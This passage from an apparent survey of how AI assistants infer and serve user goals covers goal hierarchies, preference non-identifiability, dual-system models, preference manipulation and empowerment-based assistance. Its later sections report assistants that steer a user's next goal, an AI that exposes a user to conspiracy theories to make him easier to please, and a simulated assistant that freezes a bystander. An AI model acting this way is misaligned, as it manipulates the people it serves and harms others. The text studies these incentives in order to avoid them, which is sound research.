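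Duan and colleagues used the simulator to test assistants, not to train them. Models from 2025 handled stated goals much better than unstated ones that followed from the person or the situation. GPT-5, for example, scored 76.9 for completing stated goals and 48.9 for unstated ones. This gap would be hard to detect if profiles and tasks were combined at random, because the profile would give no information about the task.

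None of these studies measured what an assistant gains from training on goals that fit the user. A fair test would train one assistant on *LifeSim*'s goal sequences and another on the same goals shuffled between people and days. Both would see every goal equally often, so any difference in how well they later helped real people would come from learning when and for whom each goal is likely.

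## Which goal in the hierarchy an assistant should serve

An assistant can infer a user's goals correctly and still not know which of them to help with. Suppose a user fetches coffee to stay awake, and wants to stay awake to finish a report. The assistant could fetch the coffee, bring something else with caffeine, draft part of the report, or suggest that the user sleep and finish in the morning. Serving a higher goal gives the assistant more ways to help, but also more ways to do something the user would object to.

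### When the coffee runs out

Take a user who fetches coffee every morning, either to stay awake or for the taste. Both aims predict the same trip to the coffee machine, so even a thousand mornings leave the odds between them unchanged. The aims lead to different choices only when the coffee runs out and the assistant has to bring tea or decaf instead:

| User's aim | Value of tea | Value of decaf |
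|---|---|---|
| Staying awake | 8 | 0 |
| Taste | 2 | 8 |

If the probability of wakefulness is $p$, tea is worth $8p + 2(1-p)$ on average and decaf is worth $8(1-p)$. Tea is the better choice when $p$ exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. At even odds, the assistant should bring tea, which is worth 5 compared with 4 for decaf.

Evidence from other situations can change this. If people who drink coffee for the taste are four times as likely to drink it after dinner, seeing the user do so once lowers $p$ from 0.5 to 0.2. Decaf is then worth 6.4 and tea 3.2. The assistant could also ask, as the doors-and-keys assistants did, provided the user knows the answer.

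An assistant that serves only the goal "fetch coffee" has no reason to bring either drink. It needs to know at least the goal directly above it in the hierarchy, which is the user's reason for wanting coffee.

### A subsystem with its own aim

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, describes a hierarchy whose levels may have different aims. In his example, a robot has to move object A into storage. Its top level plans to grip A, a lower level finds object B in the way, and a still lower level has to grip B. That lowest level first turns on some music. The robot then moves B aside and stores A.

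Armstrong sketches two programs that would both make the robot turn on the radio. In the first, the lowest level's only goal is to grip B, but it contains the false belief that turning on the radio will achieve this. In the second, the lowest level has two goals, gripping B and enjoyment, and the radio provides the enjoyment. The robot behaves the same way under both programs, but turning on the radio is a mistake only in the first.

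Breaking the radio could distinguish the two programs. The one with the false belief would grip B and carry on, while the other would keep trying the radio even after gripping B. But a helper would still have to decide whether the subsystem's enjoyment matters. Armstrong thinks the "true goal" of such a system is underspecified. He would give the subsystem's aim more weight if the subsystem resembled an independent being and its enjoyment resembled real enjoyment.

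He would also look at how the system changes itself. If another part of the robot regularly recommended deleting the enjoyment goal, that would suggest storage is the main goal. A company's legal department, by contrast, may protect working conditions even when this reduces profits, which suggests that profit isn't the company's only goal.

### The route as part of the goal

Another alignment researcher, Charlie Steiner, argues that how a person gets from a broad aim to a concrete task is part of what they value. He models people as "context agents". A context is a simplified model of the world with its own states and actions, and choosing an action in one context can set the goal in another. "Go to the store" is a single action in a plan to get groceries and the goal of a more detailed plan that begins with putting on shoes. Contexts can lead back to each other. If a cyclist's light fails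 on the way to the store, the new plan to buy batteries leads to "go to the store" again, with a different purpose.

These steps contain common sense that the broad goal leaves out. "Get some groceries" normally means buying them, though robbing the neighbour would also achieve the goal. Steiner worries about an AI that is given the goal "do good things" and looks for the easiest outcome that qualifies. An AI that instead moves from doing good to choosing a cause, and then to curing malaria, stays closer to what people mean. It may miss a better plan that no person would think of, but Steiner is willing to treat that limit as a legitimate expression of human values.

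If a user wants coffee to stay awake, an alarm that rings every five minutes would also keep them awake, but tea is much closer to what they chose.

However, some parts of a route are only habits, like the taxi in Cundy and Filan's example. Mentioning the bicycle does little harm, since the traveller can say no. Respecting the user's route seems more important when the assistant acts without asking.

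### Two systems and a donut

*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* models a person as having two systems whose rewards can conflict. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slow and deliberate. For someone on a diet, a donut has a reward of 1 for system 1 and −1 for system 2, while a kale smoothie has a reward of 0 for system 1 and 1 for system 2. The person maximises system 2's reward minus a self-control penalty of $\psi$ for each unit of system 1 reward forgone. The donut therefore scores −1 and the smoothie scores $1 - \psi$, so the person chooses the smoothie only if $\psi$ is at most 2.

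If the snack is for tomorrow, both systems discount its value, but system 1 does so more steeply. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the person chooses kale if $\psi$ is at most $2 \times 0.99/0.6 = 3.3$. Someone with $\psi = 3$ orders kale for tomorrow but eats a donut today.

In a simulation with $\psi = 5$, an agent took a detour around the donut to reach the kale, but ate the donut if it started close by. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred that the agent liked donuts, even with plenty of data and the correct discount rates. An assistant using this result would offer the agent a donut. A model with both systems inferred that only system 1 liked donuts, although its inferences could still be wrong if it misrepresented how system 1 anticipates later choices.

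However, the model identifies the "true" goal only because it assumes that system 2's reward is the person's true utility. Under the opposite assumption, the same results would favour the donut. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) also favours the long-term goal in its scoring rule for chat models. The rule marks whether a reply has shifted towards an immediate preference that conflicts with the goal, for example by suggesting an easier option that undermines it. The rule takes the long-term goal as given, so it doesn't account for a user who has sensibly given up the diet.

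### Separating goals from mistakes

To tell a goal from a mistake, an observer has to know how the person turns goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that an observer cannot learn this from behaviour alone. They define a planner $p$ as any function that maps a reward function $R$ to behaviour. A pair $(p, R)$ explains the behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. One possible planner produces $\pi$ for every $R$, so every reward function is compatible with every behaviour.

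The coffee drinker's behaviour therefore has some absurd explanations:

- The user values nothing and fetches coffee regardless.
- The user values each action they take for its own sake, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The user dislikes every action they take, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

More observation can't rule these out, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. For example, if the user chooses tea when the coffee runs out, this is evidence that they wanted coffee to stay awake rather than for its taste only if the observer assumes that the user chooses substitutes sensibly.

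Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can't reliably distinguish their reward from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and reward. Running any valid pair produces the behaviour, and a few more instructions turn the behaviour into one of the absurd pairs, so the absurd pairs are almost as short as the shortest valid explanation. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little length.

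They also argue, without proving it, that a reasonable explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify every bias, such as how much the last digits of someone's social security number affect what they will pay for goods, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

### How strong is the argument?

One objection is that a person's behaviour may have no shorter description than their actual desires and planning flaws, even if that description is long. The absurd pairs would then have to contain this reasonable pair and add to it, so a search for the shortest program would find the reasonable pair first. Scientists still find simplicity useful in physics, where the laws and initial conditions also have contrived rivals.

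Armstrong replies that a reasonable pair also produces an account of the person's biases, so it must be longer than a program that produces only the behaviour, unless there is a simple way to derive the biases from the behaviour. Nobody has found such a way, but this is fairly weak evidence that none exists, since nobody has found a short program for human behaviour either.

The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. If its two minus signs take ten bits, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit would make it about 1,000 times less likely than the reasonable pair. But a planner that minimises costs is as easy to write as one that maximises rewards, so the reasonable pair could just as easily be the one that needs the extra signs.

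Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring what people want. People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. The Boltzmann formula is one such assumption. A designer can use it to infer that someone who fetches coffee wants coffee, but part of that conclusion comes from the designer's assumption rather than the data.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that assuming the wrong $\beta$ only rescales the inferred reward. For example, assuming half the true value doubles the inferred rewards. The resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch. If the person demonstrating a task is slightly mistaken about its objective, the learner learns this bias too, and more demonstrations do not remove it.

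*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that when actions vary continuously, tiny errors in the behaviour model can cause almost unlimited errors in the inferred reward parameters. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that ambiguity and wrong assumptions can never realistically be eliminated, except possibly in very narrow domains.

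Schwarzer and colleagues avoid the need for a model of how people plan by collecting behaviour from tasks where the reward is known and training a network to predict rewards directly from it. They prove that, with enough data, this approaches the best possible inference. The people in training must behave the same way as the people who later use the system. The method did almost as well as possible on an earlier benchmark of flawed behaviour and also worked on simulated robot tasks.

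For the coffee drinker, the training data could come from people who have said why they drink coffee. If 80% of those with the same habits said it was for the taste, the assistant should bring decaf. But researchers would mostly have to rely on what people say about their higher purposes, which may also be wrong, whereas in a robot task they can assign the target themselves.

### Steering the next goal

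A goal-selection model creates another problem because the assistant can change the situation in which the user chooses. Suppose the assistant takes action $a$ and receives reward $V_g$ for helping with whatever goal $g$ the user adopts next. Its expected reward is

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a) \sum_g P(g \mid G, g_t, s')\, V_g(s')$$

The assistant can increase this sum by helping more effectively, or by making the user more likely to adopt a goal that is easy to serve.

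For example, say an assistant succeeds 90% of the time when helping with tea and 40% when helping with breakfast. The user normally chooses each with probability 0.5, but chooses tea with probability 0.8 if the cups are already out. If each success is worth 1, leaving the kitchen alone is worth $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65$ and putting the cups out is worth $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80$. The assistant puts the cups out because it is better at helping with tea. If it modeled the user's choice of goal as random regardless of the cups, both actions would be worth 0.65 and it would have no reason to interfere.

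Scoring subgoals by how much they contribute to the top-level goal can remove this incentive. If the user is hungry, so that breakfast is worth 1 and tea only 0.2, leaving the kitchen alone is worth 0.29 and putting out the cups is worth 0.22. But this works only if the assistant has inferred the right top-level goal and can't also influence that goal.

Leaving goal selection out of the model doesn't reliably prevent an assistant from steering people. An assistant trained by trial and error with real people could learn to do this without representing their goals explicitly. An explicit model of goal selection would at least let the designer estimate how much the assistant steers them.

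### Which version of the user counts

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the case where even the top-level goal can change. In their model, the assistant's action affects both the next state of the world and the person's next reward function. The person's earlier and later selves may then disagree about what the assistant should have done.

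In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially objects, so the first exposure is worth −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore expose him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

Judging everything by Bob's original wishes avoids this, but if he started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one. It can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

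Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Wishes the assistant serves | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The user's wishes at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| The user's final wishes | Ignores any objections the user had earlier |
| The user's initial wishes | Can lock them in, or make the later user unhappy |
| Those the user would have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping the user develop better wishes |
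| Current wishes, without changing how they develop | May leave the assistant almost nothing it can do |
| Current wishes, looking only one step ahead | Can favour clickbait that later disappoints |
| One set the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to choose |
| Every set the user could have, with none worse off than under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

In the dual-system model, the designer chooses which goals to serve by treating system 2 as correct. Designing an assistant to always serve the top-level goal is a similar choice. Carroll and colleagues suspect there may be no objective that is right in every case, but point out that people still help each other in ways they find acceptable.

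*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast an assistant may shift a person's preferences, relative to a baseline. A designer could apply this to goal selection. In the kitchen, putting out the cups raises the probability that the person chooses tea from 0.5 to 0.8. A limit of 0.1 on such changes would require the assistant to leave the cups in the cupboard. The limit could also block useful influence. Telling the person that the milk has gone off may change their next goal more than the cups do, and they would surely want to know.

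### Helping without inferring goals

Some researchers think the assistant should increase the user's *empowerment* instead of trying to choose among the user's goals. Empowerment measures how much the user's actions affect what happens next. Formally, it is the mutual information between the user's actions and later states. If a user is equally likely to try any of four doors and each leads to a different room, their choice carries two bits of information about where they end up, but it carries none if every door is locked. An assistant can therefore increase the user's empowerment by unlocking the doors, even if it doesn't know which room the user wants.

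This approach avoids much of the difficulty of separating goals from mistakes, remains useful when people change their minds, and discourages the assistant from taking over decisions. In the coffee example, an assistant that can carry two cups can bring both tea and decaf and let the user choose, which gives the user a value of 8 whichever aim they have.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) turns the idea into a training method. The program learns to predict future states with and without the human's latest action as an input. It then rewards the assistant for reaching situations where that input changes the prediction more.

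*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies empowerment to coding assistants. Such assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then includes a decision the programmer disagrees with. Ellis and colleagues train theirs to write only the predictable part. During training, a language model estimates the probability of each next piece of text, and the target suggestion is the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a cutoff.

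If four successive pieces of a suggestion have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.5, their combined probability is 0.90 after three pieces and 0.45 after four. With the cutoff of about 0.80 used in the simulations, the suggestion stops after the third piece, just before the programmer has a real choice to make.

In a study of 18 people, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained model limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other model, and deleted less of the text they had accepted. It made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, so each person accepted about 17 from it and 21 from the other model. Participants seem to have preferred fewer interruptions to extra text.

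In simulated programming, the empowerment method more than doubled the strongest baseline's success rate with one assistant model. But neither comparison included an assistant that explicitly inferred the programmer's goal, so the results don't show that empowerment works better than goal inference. The method also relies on predicting what the programmer will write, and a language model that can confidently predict the next line may already represent a good deal about the program's purpose.

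*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the idea to groups of people. Its objective considers the goals people might have, on the grounds that their actual goals change and can't be identified. It still requires assumptions about planning, because it needs a model of how people act given each goal.

### Options people do not want

More options are not always better. The dieter who walks around the donut is trying to avoid the option of eating it, and some people pay a trainer to get them out of bed. An assistant that maximised empowerment might work against the dieter by putting the donut back within reach.

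Giving one person more options can also leave someone else with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes to help one user in a small grid, with a bystander nearby. They measured how often the bystander had less control over later states than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses control: empowerment | Bystander loses control: goal inference |
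|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but empowerment was clearly less harmful in the other two. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant froze the bystander because it treated their movements as interference. Even the better method harmed the bystander in more than a quarter of the grids. Also rewarding the assistant for the bystander's empowerment often helped the bystander but significantly reduced the user's reward.

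Empowerment also doesn't determine which option to provide when the assistant can provide only one. If the assistant can carry only one cup, tea and decaf each give the coffee drinker one extra choice, so the assistant still has to estimate why they drink coffee.

A designer can combine the two approaches. Suppose bringing both drinks takes extra effort worth 1 point, leaving a value of 7. Tea alone is worth more than this only if the probability of wakefulness is above 5/6, and decaf alone only if that probability is below 1/8. In between, the assistant should bring both and let the user choose.
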